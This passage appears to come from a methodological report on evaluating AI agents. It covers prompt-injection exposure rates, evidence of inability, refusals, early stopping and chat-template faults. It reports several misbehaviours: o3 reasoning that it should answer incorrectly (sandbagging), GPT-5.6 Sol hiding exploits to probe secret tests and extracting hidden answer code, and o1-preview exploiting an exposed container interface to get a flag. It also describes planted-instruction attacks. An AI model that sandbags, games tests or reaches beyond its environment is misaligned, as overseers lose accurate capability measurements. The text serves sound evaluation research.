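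If Xiao had skipped the replay, those 12 pairs would have counted as cases where the agent resisted the warning. With a system prompt urging caution, Gemini 3 Flash gave in to the fake warning in 44 of the 51 working pairs (86.3%). Including all 63 pairs would have lowered that rate to about 70%, making Gemini look noticeably more robust because of a fault in the order system.

The replay is the easiest of these checks to copy. In the cyber range, a script would open the configuration file with the agent's own file reader, and the evaluator would see the blank reply before spending any money on the model. Because the replay follows one known path through the task, it shows only that the environment can return the stimulus when it is requested in the expected way. A live agent may request it differently or not at all. Even after Shaw's checks, Llama failed to reach the planted text in 2 of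 43 scenarios.

### Measuring exposure

The *exposure rate* is the share of runs in which the logs show that the model received the stimulus. Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Harm*, define it as

*exposure rate = runs with exposure ÷ all evaluated runs*

and give an unusually full account of how they decided which runs to count. Their test gives agents finance, law and consulting tasks in simulated offices containing 115 to 328 files, some of which an attacker has planted or altered. A run counts as exposed if a tool's reply contained the core of the planted instruction, meaning both the requested action and its target. It counts even if the agent ignored the instruction. A filename doesn't count, and neither does anything the agent itself wrote.

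Software first searches the tool replies for the full text of the instruction, ignoring differences in formatting. If it finds no match, a language model reads all the replies and looks for an altered version, since a tool may add line numbers or break up a web address. The language model checked 426 of 1,440 runs and found 42 in which the model being tested had received the instruction but the text search had missed it. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this was true of 10 of the 23 runs in which the text search had found no match. The language model agreed with a human labeller on 95% of the 40 cases that both had labelled.

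The procedure searches what the tools returned, which is the same as what the model received only if the scaffold passed all of it on. If the scaffold trims long outputs, the evaluator should search the trimmed version.

Across the 12 models, the average exposure rate was 73%, but it varied a lot with the kind of attack. It was 89% when the attacker had planted instructions in advance in files with names relevant to the task. It fell to 62% when a background program waited for the agent to read a file, then replaced it with an altered version. An agent that reads each file only once will rarely see the altered version.

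These differences affect how to interpret an attack success rate of zero. GPT-6 Astra's rate was zero both for instructions planted in advance and for those that depended on the background program. But it received the instruction in 24 of 30 runs in the first case and in only 5 in the second, so the second zero is much weaker evidence that the model would resist.

Yang and colleagues treat a low exposure rate as a sign of robustness, which is only partly convincing. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest average exposure rate of the 12, at 33%, but it also had by far the lowest score on the actual work, so it probably avoided the planted text partly by not doing the job. Under the attack with the background program, it received the instruction in 4 of 30 runs and the attack succeeded in 4 of 30, which suggests it obeyed every time it received the instruction. But Astra's average exposure was also low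 (49%) and its work was about average, so low exposure doesn't always mean an agent is weak.

Another of their experiments should worry anyone who designs a capability test around a particular file. They picked a file that the agent had read in a previous run and planted the instruction there. GPT-5.6 Terra received instructions placed at the top of such a file in only 20% of new runs, and those placed near a relevant keyword in 45%. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 20% and 60%. Agents may search a long file for what they need and read only the part around it. So if the agent opens the configuration file in a trial run of the cyber range, the designer can't assume that it will open the file in later runs, or that it will read as far as the password.

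The position of the stimulus within the run also matters. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) tested 20 scenarios with the planted text in the reply to the agent's first tool call, its second, and so on. From the first call to the third, each extra step cut the odds of a successful attack by about two-thirds. The drop came from the length of the tasks, not from growing resistance, because with each step of delay the agent finished its work before the text appeared in three or four more scenarios. Similarly, a clue on the fourth machine in a cyber range tests only the runs that got past the first three.

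Exposure figures also depend on the matching rule. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a search of 15,960 transcripts of attacks on agents, which found the first exposure in 92.4% of them. By subtraction, 448 of the 1,207 runs with no located exposure still ended in the unsafe action. Either the search missed the planted text in many of those runs, or the agents took the unsafe action without seeing it.

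The search for planted text was also looser for online services than for local files. For services, it accepted a match with any fragment of the affected field, including parts the attacker had not changed. It located exposures in 97% of service runs, compared with 69% of file runs. Over all runs, the two kinds of attack succeeded almost equally often (58% and 56%). Among runs with a located exposure, attacks through files appear clearly stronger, with a success rate of 66% compared with 58% for services, but some of that gap may come from the search rule rather than the agents.

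Agents can also produce the target behaviour without receiving the stimulus. In the simulated apps of Lia and Dipta, one kind of planted message asked the agent to override the user's wishes, for example by paying someone else. Agents did what the message asked in 7.1% of runs where it never reached them, since an agent can pay the wrong person by mistake. For messages asking for something unrelated to the task, the figure was 0.2%. A capability test has the same problem when an agent can guess a weak password, because breaking in is then not evidence that the agent found and read the file.

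All of these measurements come from prompt-injection tests, where the stimulus is a planted sentence or two. A password or a flag is easier to match because it is one exact string. A laboratory protocol or the output of a network scan is harder because the agent may receive only part of it, so the evaluator has to decide in advance how much is enough.

### Should only exposed runs count?

If an agent never received the stimulus, its failure says little about what it would have done with it. The obvious remedy is to drop such runs and calculate the success rate among the exposed ones. Wang and colleagues report both figures, which they call net and effective attack success:

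*net rate = S ÷ N*

*effective rate = S ÷ (N − U)*

Here *S* is the number of successful attacks, *N* the number of attacks attempted, and *U* the number in which the agent certainly never reached the place where the text was to appear. The two rates can differ widely. Of 48 attacks on personal-assistant tasks, 1 succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, a small Llama model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, for a net rate of 2.1%. But the model had reached the planted text in only 4 of the 48, so the effective rate was 25%. It also scored just 22.9% on the ordinary tasks. The net rate therefore makes an agent that seldom reached the planted text look very secure, while the effective rate is based on only four attempts.

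On the command-line tasks, CaMeL had a perfect net rate of 0%, but its effective rate was undefined because the agent did not reach the planted text in any of the 45 attacks.

Wang and colleagues counted a run as an unsuccessful attack if it crashed or if they could not tell whether the agent had reached the text. This avoids inflating the attack success rate, but a dangerous-capability evaluation that copied the rule would treat crashed runs as evidence of safety.

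Counting only exposed runs can also change how models compare. In Lia and Dipta's results, GPT-5.6 Terra followed unrelated planted requests in 19% of all runs and Qwen3 235B in 13%, but Terra also received the request more often, in 63% of its runs compared with 40% for Qwen. In exposed runs, the two followed it at almost the same rate, 30% for Terra and 31% for Qwen.

Exposure depends partly on what the agent does, which complicates the case for the exposed-only figure. Across the 16 models that Lia and Dipta tested, the share of runs in which a planted message reached the agent correlated strongly (0.95 to 0.97) with the model's success on the same tasks without planted messages. This happened even though, in most scenarios, the user asked the agent to read its messages first. Better agents look at more things, so the exposed runs are a selected group, and probably a more capable one.

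Experimental psychologists encountered a version of this problem long ago. Someone studying how anxiety affects memory might show half the participants a frightening film, then ask everyone how anxious they feel. This is a *manipulation check*, which tests whether the treatment had its intended effect before anyone interprets the results. If the film frightened nobody, an unchanged memory score is not evidence about anxiety's effect on memory. However, dropping the individual participants whom the film left calm would undermine the random assignment that was meant to make the two groups alike, because it would remove calm people from only one group.

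An exposure check is closer to confirming that the film played, and a log is better evidence of that than a questionnaire. The same warning about dropping people applies to exposure checks.

Suppose an evaluator runs the cyber range 200 times with one model, everything works, and nobody can reach the database without the password. In 80 runs the agent happens to start by surveying the machine carefully, and in the other 120 it rushes ahead.

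| | Careful runs | Hasty runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Agent opened the file and received the password | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Agent reached the database | 30 | 2 | 32 |

The success rate is 32 out of 200 (16%) over all runs and 32 out of 80 (40%) among exposed runs. Careful runs succeed half the time once they have the password, and hasty runs succeed a tenth of the time. If the evaluator had put the password in the agent's opening instructions, so that every run received it, and these rates had stayed the same, 40 careful runs and 12 hasty ones would have succeeded, or 26% of all runs. The exposed-only rate of 40% overestimates how often this model succeeds when given the password, because three quarters of the exposed runs were careful ones. The overall rate of 16% underestimates this, but it correctly measures how often the agent gets in unaided.

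Suppose the file reader randomly returns a blank reply in half of the runs where the agent opens the file. Now only 40 runs receive the password, 30 careful and 10 hasty, and 16 of them reach the database. The overall rate drops to 8%. The evaluator finds the fault in the logs and excludes the 40 runs with blank replies. That leaves 16 successes in 160 runs, or 10%, still well below the 16% that a working tool would have given.

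Only an agent that opens the file can encounter the fault, so discarding the faulty runs mostly discards careful ones. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring how often the agent opens the file separately from how often it succeeds when the tool works. The agent opened the file in 80 of 200 runs (40%), and it succeeded in 16 of the 40 where the tool worked (40%). Multiplying these rates gives the correct overall success rate of 16%. This only works if the fault occurs at random and the logs show every request for the file. If the tool fails every time, as it would with a plain permissions error, the second rate can't be measured. Evaluators can then only rerun the test or put bounds on the missing result, which a later section covers.

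Which success rate to report first depends on the claim. If finding the stimulus is part of the dangerous skill, as it is when a real intruder has to hunt for passwords, evaluators should lead with the rate over all runs, provided they have shown that the tools could deliver the stimulus. If the claim is about what the model can do with the information once it has it, the exposed-only rate is more relevant, but it needs a warning about selection. Evaluators should report both rates whenever the exposure rate is well below 100% or differs between the models being compared, along with the numbers of runs, exposed runs and successes. They should also explain why the model didn't receive the stimulus in the unexposed runs, since an agent never opening the file is a different finding from a tool returning a blank.

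It is often better to design the evaluation so that this choice doesn't arise. An evaluator interested in the later stages of the attack can give the agent the password at the start of every run and measure the search for it as a separate task. Wang and colleagues' software can also replay a recorded run up to the moment when the stimulus appears and let the agent continue from there, though they did not use this option for their main results. With replay, every run starts from the same point, and the agent's own actions can't affect whether it gets the stimulus. But the early steps are no longer the agent's own, so such a test can't show whether it would have got that far.

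## When a failed attempt counts as evidence of inability

Suppose the logs of the invented cyber range show that the agent received the database password in all ten runs and never got into the database. The evaluator would like to conclude that the model doesn't have the skill. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. If the model had the capability, it would have solved this task in at least some minimum share of runs.
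2. It solved the task in none of them.
3. So it probably lacks the capability.

The score bears only on the second step. The first is a claim about what a capable model would have done in these particular runs, and it needs five things to be true:

- *Delivery.* The model received everything the test depends on.
- *Working tools.* The tools it needed worked, or it had a realistic way around the broken ones.
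- *Willingness.* The model tried to solve the task.
- *Sufficient budget.* It had enough turns, tokens and time for a capable model to finish.
- *Correct scoring.* The grader would have recorded a success as a success.

A model can *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, without saying so. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3, an OpenAI model, reasoned that it would be penalized for doing well on physics questions, so it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". An evaluator who couldn't read that reasoning would take those answers for honest mistakes.

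The evaluator also has to decide what the minimum share is. A model that can do the task one time in a hundred will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time, so ten runs can't rule out a skill that unreliable. (A later section covers how many runs it takes.)

Running more trials doesn't make up for failing to check that the tools work. Suppose a capable model would solve the task in 30% of runs where its tools work, and a model without the skill never would. The capable model would then have a 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, chance of failing ten runs in a row, so ten failures are good evidence of inability. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that some fault, such as a file reader with the wrong permissions, makes every run fail. The capable model's chance of ten failures rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.028, or about 22%. More runs can't bring the chance of it failing every time below 20% unless the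 evaluators also check for the fault.

An evaluator can therefore reach one of three verdicts. The capability is *shown* if the agent genuinely succeeded at least once. The result is *evidence of inability* if the agent never succeeded and the evaluator has verified all five conditions. It is *inconclusive* if the agent never succeeded and at least one condition is unverified. An unverified condition may have held, but a score of zero doesn't show whether it did.

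A single success can show that an agent has a capability, but a failure is evidence of inability only if the run was sound. Suppose the file reader returned a blank in seven of ten runs, the agent refused in two, and in the last one it found the password and got into the database. That run shows the agent has the capability, though the other nine leave its success rate uncertain. If the agent had instead tried and failed in the tenth run with a working file reader, that run would be the evaluator's only evidence of inability.

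### Harmless because it couldn't act

Unwillingness can look like inability in a capability test. Tests of disposition have the reverse problem, because an agent that is unable to misbehave can seem well behaved. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, measured how often this happens with agents that operate a phone.

The researchers collected 700 moments from real sessions in more than 130 Chinese Android apps, each at a point where the agent's next action could be unsafe. For example, a user has asked the agent to download a song, and the screen offers a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user first, and the unsafe one is to tap "subscribe". The researchers compared the agent's action with both, and put anything that matched neither, such as a tap on an irrelevant part of the screen, in a third category for failing to do anything useful.

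An ordinary safety score would count that third outcome as harmless. The table shows what that score would miss. The first two rows cover the 684 cases that software could score, and the last two cover an experiment in which five models worked on a 200-case subset with and without screenshots.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Harmless (safe + neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
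| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| Five models, with screenshots | 51.7% | 13.0% | 35.3% | 87.0% |
| The same five, without screenshots | 18.9% | 4.1% | 77.0% | 95.9% |

Claude and AutoGLM look about equally harmless, but AutoGLM made the safe choice a third as often. It mostly did nothing relevant.

The screenshot experiment is close to a deliberate silent failure. Without the image, the third outcome rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, and safe actions fell by almost two thirds. The agents could no longer see the screen, but anyone who counted only unsafe actions would have concluded that they had become safer.

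Across the eight models in the main test, success on ordinary phone tasks correlated strongly (0.906) with the ability to avoid the third outcome, but only weakly (0.239) with the share of safe choices among relevant actions. The sample is small, and AutoGLM is far weaker than the other models. Without it, the first correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.79, which is still fairly strong.

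Even an agent in the third category, which did nothing useful, may have been able to do the task. Tang and colleagues warn that this category mixes failures caused by poor visual perception, unfamiliar apps, inaccurate pointing and badly formatted output. Its frequency also depends on instructions. When they told the agents that they could act without asking again if the user had already authorised something, the share of outcomes in this category rose from 30.0% to 46.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but fell slightly for GPT-5.5.

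This test measures disposition through single decisions on a phone. A capability test doesn't need to separate safe from unsafe choices. But the grader in a cyber range records every "neither" as a failure, and the screenshot experiment measures how many "neither" results a missing input can produce.

### Checking that the model can use tools at all

In the prompt-injection audit described in the previous section, Shaw used a check that takes less work. Before measuring security, Shaw gave each of four models ten trivial tool-use tasks with no attack in them. GPT-5.6 Terra, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B made valid tool calls on all ten. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B made none, because it wrote ordinary text where the harness expected a structured request. An agent like that will never e-mail the attacker, so its attack success rate would be close to zero, but Shaw calls the agent "unmeasurable rather than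 secure".

An earlier report attributed Gemma's total failure on legitimate tasks to an inability to use tools. Gemma's score of ten out of ten on the probe contradicts this, and Shaw traces the failure to files and e-mails missing from the environment.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a score of zero out of ten on trivial tool tasks should make the main result inconclusive, even though it looks like inability. Qwen's text may have contained sensible requests that the harness couldn't parse. METR's 2024 guidelines count a failure to follow simple formatting as a spurious failure. An attacker could fix the formatting problem by fine-tuning the model a little or by writing a more forgiving parser. A score of ten out of ten shows only that the basic tools work on trivial tasks, and wouldn't reveal that the agent lacks permission to read a password file.

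*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, makes the check more specific by pairing every risky task with a harmless twin. If the agent fails the twin, the benchmark excludes the pair, even if the agent behaved well on the risky task. The agent may fail the twin because it lacks the skill or because it refuses too much, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between these causes.

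Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can pair a dangerous task with a harmless twin, but they shouldn't exclude pairs in which the agent fails the twin. If an agent can't log in to a database when the user supplies the password and permission, the tools may be broken, or the model may be too weak to break into anything. Excluding the pair would discard cases of real inability, which the evaluation is trying to detect. The twin is more useful when the agent solves it but fails the dangerous version. The shared tools then evidently work, and the evaluator can check whether the agent refused, ran out of budget or got stuck.

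### Refusals and blocked requests

A refusal is evidence about what a user can get from a product, but it is very weak evidence about what the model can do, because fine-tuning or a well-designed prompt can often remove the refusal.

Effective safeguards make a capability test on the finished product less informative, because the model may refuse tasks it can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to talk it into disallowed cyber work, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI notes that its published exploit results reflect a special access programme for defenders, not the configuration that ordinary customers get. An outside evaluator who ran the same tasks on the ordinary product would probably have received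 mostly refusals. If the harness scored those as failures, one of the most capable cyber models so far would have looked incapable.

The usual remedy for refusals is to test a version of the model without the safety training. This doesn't always change the result. OpenAI's 2024 *o1 system card* reports that the final version of o1-preview did about as well on capture-the-flag tasks as a version without the extra safety training, which suggests that refusals were not lowering its score. But evaluators have to run the comparison to find out, since refusal rates can vary a great deal between models, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, which a later section covers.

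Sometimes the provider blocks a request before the model can act on it. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tests agents against deliberately vulnerable practice machines. Anthropic's restrictions on high-risk cyber activity interrupted some of the early runs with Claude Opus 4.8, until the researchers obtained approved access. They recorded the interrupted runs as provider failures and did not count them. In the baseline runs they did count, Claude solved each of the three machines in all three attempts. If they had scored the interrupted runs as failures, the success rate would have depended partly on how quickly Anthropic approved their application.

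In general, they count a run as a measurement of the agent's reasoning only if the target worked as intended and the agent's own behaviour ended the run. A service that didn't start, a lost network connection, a crash, a usage limit or a policy refusal makes the run inadmissible, as does a turn limit that stops an agent while it is still making progress.

This is a good rule for most of the hard cases, but it isn't enough for an evaluator who needs evidence of inability, because an agent's own behaviour includes giving up on tasks it may be able to do.

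### Agents that stop early

In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested what happens when the evaluator doesn't let the agent give up. They used ExploitBench's 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each task has 16 levels of achievement, or flags, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The agent can submit any number of attempts and see which flags it has earned.

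The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and each run had a budget of 2,000 turns. Under the benchmark's original stopping rule, a run ends when the agent replies without requesting a tool. This happened before the budget ran out in 96.7% of DeepSeek's runs and 92.7% of MiMo's, often because the agent had said that further progress was infeasible.

In a second set of runs, the software answered each such reply with a fixed message asking the agent to continue, and had the model summarise its work when the conversation grew too long. The average number of flags rose from 3.07 to 4.90 for DeepSeek and from 3.02 to 5.39 for MiMo. The models, tasks and turn limit were unchanged, so the original scores had partly measured when the agents chose to stop.

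Progress then slowed. DeepSeek gained an average of 1.57 flags between turns 101 and 200 but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600, by which time 42% of its turns were attempts to stop. This slowdown may not have reflected the model's real limit, though an evaluator could reasonably have read it that way. The researchers noticed that the agent's summaries often described some goal as impossible, and that this judgment carried over into later stretches of the run. So they had the software start a fresh context whenever attempts to stop became frequent, and told the model to record such judgments as unproven.

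With these changes, MiMo's coverage (the share of flags reached in at least one of three runs) rose to 67.0% on the 21 tasks that Claude Mythos Preview could fully exploit in an earlier evaluation. Its coverage was 32.4% under the original stopping rule and 53.3% with the simpler reminders. GPT-5.5 reached 58.6% on the same tasks in the benchmark's own 300-turn evaluation, so MiMo looks far behind GPT-5.5 under the original rule but ahead of it with better handling, though with many more turns.

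The agents' judgments of what was possible were unreliable. After declaring a goal impossible, DeepSeek still achieved it 10.6% of the time in the runs with reminders, and MiMo 13.7%. The rates were about twice as high in comparable runs without such a declaration. That difference overstates how well the declarations predict failure, because an agent that reaches a goal early has no chance to call it impossible.

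If an agent stops with plenty of budget left, the result is inconclusive until the evaluator has made it continue. METR's guidelines likewise list giving up despite a large remaining budget as a spurious failure. They class dropping one particular approach too easily as a tradeoff instead, because teaching the agent to persist may make it waste time on other tasks.

An evaluator cannot push an agent on forever or try every way of managing its context. Kang and colleagues made two rounds of improvements, and each raised the score. An evaluator who has tried reminders and fresh starts and sees no gain over several hundred turns has much better evidence of inability than one who accepted the agent's first "this is not exploitable". That evidence still applies only to the model with known elicitation methods.

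### Runs that hit a limit

When a limit stops an agent that is still making progress, the run doesn't show whether the agent could succeed with a larger budget. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that when timeouts interrupt runs, small gains in efficiency produce large differences in accuracy, so two equally skilled models can get very different scores if one works slightly faster.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent was still making progress. *Big Enough to Break Out* calls a run a *stall* if the agent goes a sustained period without finding anything new or trying a meaningfully different approach. Another username or word list doesn't count as a different approach. A reviewer decides by reading the end of the transcript, and the researchers keep that passage so others can check the decision.

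Three exploratory runs in the same paper are harder to judge. Claude Opus 5 attacked a longer target and used all 60 of its allowed decisions in each run without gaining control. It never repeated a task exactly and kept recording new evidence, so it was progressing by one half of the definition. But it spent nearly all of its decisions examining and testing the same two exposed services, and in two of the runs the final record contains no attempt to exploit anything. More turns might have led to a break-in or only to more examination. The runs should be treated as inconclusive until someone extends a few of them to find out.

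### Success by cheating

The hard cases so far are failed runs by agents that may still have the ability being tested. An agent that cheats instead gets the right result in the wrong way, and the evaluator has to decide how much that result counts as evidence of ability.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled human takes on software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had for any public model on the same scaffold.

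The estimate depends almost entirely on what happens to those runs:

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. The model's ranking also depends on which figure is used. A figure of 11.3 hours would put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

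None of the three rules is clearly right. Scoring a cheating run as a failure treats it as evidence of inability, but a model that took a shortcut may well have been able to do the task honestly. Scoring it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't use. Discarding such runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

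METR doesn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to handle an inconclusive test, provided readers know that the conclusion rests on other evidence, some of it from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

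When an agent uses a shortcut in a test of a dangerous capability, its success is stronger evidence of that capability if a real attacker could use the same shortcut. A hidden answer file exists only in a test, so reading it shows little about the skill in question, though it may show a worrying disposition, which is a separate finding. Real attackers do find misconfigured servers, so exploiting one may be evidence of the skill.

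OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1 describes a capture-the-flag task in which the target machine failed to start because of a bug. The version of o1-preview without the extra safety training couldn't connect to it, so the model scanned the network and found that a control interface for the evaluation's own containers was open by mistake. It used the interface to start a new copy of the broken machine with a command that printed the flag. A grader that compares strings would have marked the task as solved, but the intended weakness was never available, so the run can't show whether the model could exploit it. The run does show that the model could find and exploit an exposed control interface, which is a real attack skill, and the evaluator should record the run as a success at that skill.

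### Acting on an inconclusive result

Developers sometimes have to act before the result is clear. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal.

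OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer. It introduced stricter security controls, paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them, and began monitoring the model for risky actions in all its agentic uses, including training and evaluation. It also said it would have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

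On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but it might have seen solutions in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. While the question was open, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

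Astra's early results were inconclusive because they were too strong to rule out a dangerous capability. Evaluators should also conclude "cannot rule out" when results are weak but they haven't verified that the test worked, though a developer is less likely to announce a verdict reached that way.

A closer example is METR's 2024 evaluation of o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The models did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. According to OpenAI's system card, METR's reasons were that the models reasoned and planned well, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had received o1-preview on September 3 and stopped testing on September 9. The evaluation therefore left the first premise unverified.

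OpenAI rated both models as low risk for autonomy based on its own evaluations. That rating may well have been correct, since those models were far weaker than today's. But no visible restriction followed when METR could not bound their capabilities, whereas the open question about Astra changed how OpenAI developed it.

### Yes-or-no decisions and endless reruns

Allowing "inconclusive" as a third verdict need not postpone the decision about whether to release a model. A developer can decide in advance to treat an inconclusive result as if the capability were present until further tests settle the matter, which is roughly how OpenAI handled Astra in August. The developer can then act without taking a broken test as evidence that the model has or lacks the capability.

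Under this policy, if evaluators demanded certainty about all five conditions, every result would be inconclusive and every model would need the strictest safeguards, which also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI, for example, expects Astra's safeguards to slow down some defensive security work. The standard must therefore be one that a careful evaluator can meet, with a fixed list of checks for each condition. Developers who want to avoid unnecessary safeguards then have a reason to fund better tests.

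A developer who dislikes a result can also call it inconclusive and rerun the test until it gets one it likes. METR guards against the most dangerous version of this with a rule that discretion over exclusions and reruns must not lower the score, so a developer who wants a low score gains nothing by discarding successes.

Rerunning failed attempts can overstate the danger, since each new attempt is another chance for a lucky guess. This matters less than understating the danger, because attackers can retry too, but the evaluator should report the number of attempts. Evaluators can also avoid reruns by counting a spurious failure as a success, which METR allows. Under METR's guidelines, every run that remains a failure should have a written explanation that a third party can check against the transcript. Evaluators can also set their own limit, such as one repair and one rerun per faulty task,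 and report anything still unresolved as inconclusive.

This scheme doesn't handle cheating well. METR's standard practice is to score cheating as failure for every model, so it doesn't involve the after-the-fact discretion that the rule forbids. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, this practice gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, the lowest of the three. A developer that published only that estimate would have reported the most reassuring number without breaking any rule about reruns. METR avoided this by publishing all three.

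## What the model actually read

A transcript is good evidence of what an agent received, but it isn't a copy of the model's input. It records separate messages, which other software converts into the single sequence of tokens that the model processes. The tokens usually match the messages, but when they don't, an agent can look incompetent for reasons that don't appear in the transcript.

### From messages to tokens

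The scaffold supplies tool descriptions and messages, each message labelled with a role such as user or assistant. A *chat template*, a small program that comes with the model, joins these into a single text and adds markers between the messages to show whose turn it is and where each message ends. The result is the *rendered prompt*, the exact text or token sequence that the model processes.

Each model learns a particular format in training. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the templates of five small open models, each of which marks up the same message differently. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 use *control tokens*, special units that mark a boundary or a role, while DeepSeek-7B-Chat uses the ordinary words "User:" and "Assistant:". El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a model given the wrong format may fail dramatically.

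Rendering can add text that the evaluator didn't write. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives its evaluation prompts for two families of open models in an appendix. The template inserts the system message "You are a helpful assistant." for Dream but not for LLaDA. That sentence is probably harmless, but providers can add much more. Anthropic, for example, adds its own system prompt of a few hundred tokens to requests that include tools. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the provider, so it can be hard to work out afterwards exactly what the agent saw. They also cite a case in which a benchmark's instructions about when to abstain conflicted with the scaffold's prompt and lowered accuracy.

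Scaffolds cut text from the model's input to fit the context window, and some providers also drop the model's reasoning from earlier steps.

The last stage turns the text into tokens. Some newer models have no separate text stage. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a program written for Kimi K3 builds the token sequence directly from the messages. (vLLM is widely used open-source software for running language models.)

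### A fault that appears only after rendering

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports results for an earlier model, Kimi K2, on a tool-calling benchmark of 4,000 requests. Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls on the official service of its developer, Moonshot AI, but 218 on vLLM. The report describes several faults in how vLLM and the chat template worked together.

Suppose the agent in the cyber range asks for the configuration file without adding commentary. On the next step, the scaffold sends that message back as part of the history. The table shows what the fault would do to the message.

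| Part of the message | In the request | In the rendered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role | assistant | A marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Commentary | Empty | `[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]` |
| Tool request | Read the configuration file | A marker that opens the tool requests, then the request |

The middle cell of the last column should be empty. vLLM had converted the empty text into a list containing an empty piece of text, which is a reasonable way to store it. But the template was written for plain text, so it printed the list as it would appear in computer code. A transcript would show an ordinary tool request, but the history the model read would include a scrap of code it seemed to have written before using the tool, which was enough to confuse Kimi K2.

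A different fault caused most of the failures. A correctly rendered prompt ends with a marker that signals the start of the assistant's turn. The template adds this marker only if it receives a particular setting. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only the settings that a template declares. Kimi's template accepted this setting without declaring it, so vLLM discarded it without raising an error. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool. In an agent evaluation, a simple scaffold would have treated such a reply as the end of the run, and the agent would have appeared to give up.

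To find the fault, the contributor rendered the conversation separately and sent the finished text to vLLM through an interface that doesn't apply a template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in the rendering. After the repairs, the number of valid tool calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007).

### Four levels of record

Evaluators may have up to four kinds of records of a model's input, listed here from least to most informative.

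| Record | Contents | Faults visible in it | Faults still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary transcript | Messages, tool requests and tool outputs as the harness displays them | Blank tool outputs, wrong instructions, refusals | Missing tool descriptions, wrong settings, cuts made after logging |
| Raw request and response | Everything the scaffold's software sent to the provider, and everything that came back | All of these, plus stop sequences and output limits that end replies early | Anything the provider adds, drops or reformats |
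| Rendered text | The single text that the template produced | Inserted system messages, missing turn markers, garbled content, dropped reasoning | Markers that look right but have the wrong tokens |
| Token sequence | The units the model processed | Any error in the input | Whether the model made use of what it received |

Two texts that look identical when rendered can have different tokens. A marker may be encoded as a single control token or as ordinary text, which a model may not recognise as a boundary. The vLLM contributor didn't need the tokens to find Kimi K2's faults, but calls tokens the "ultimate ground truth" for finding subtler ones.

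Tokens can also explain faults in what the model wrote. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes tool calls from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that arrived with no arguments or with a corrupted tool name. To the scaffold, the model appeared to have asked for a tool that didn't exist. The decoded tokens showed that the markers separating the model's reasoning, the tool's name and the arguments were missing or had run into the neighbouring text, so the parser couldn't separate the parts. In one case, the marker after the tool's name had become part of the name. The model had made a formatting error, and a clean retry followed. An evaluator with only the summary transcript could easily have concluded that the model didn't know which tools it had.

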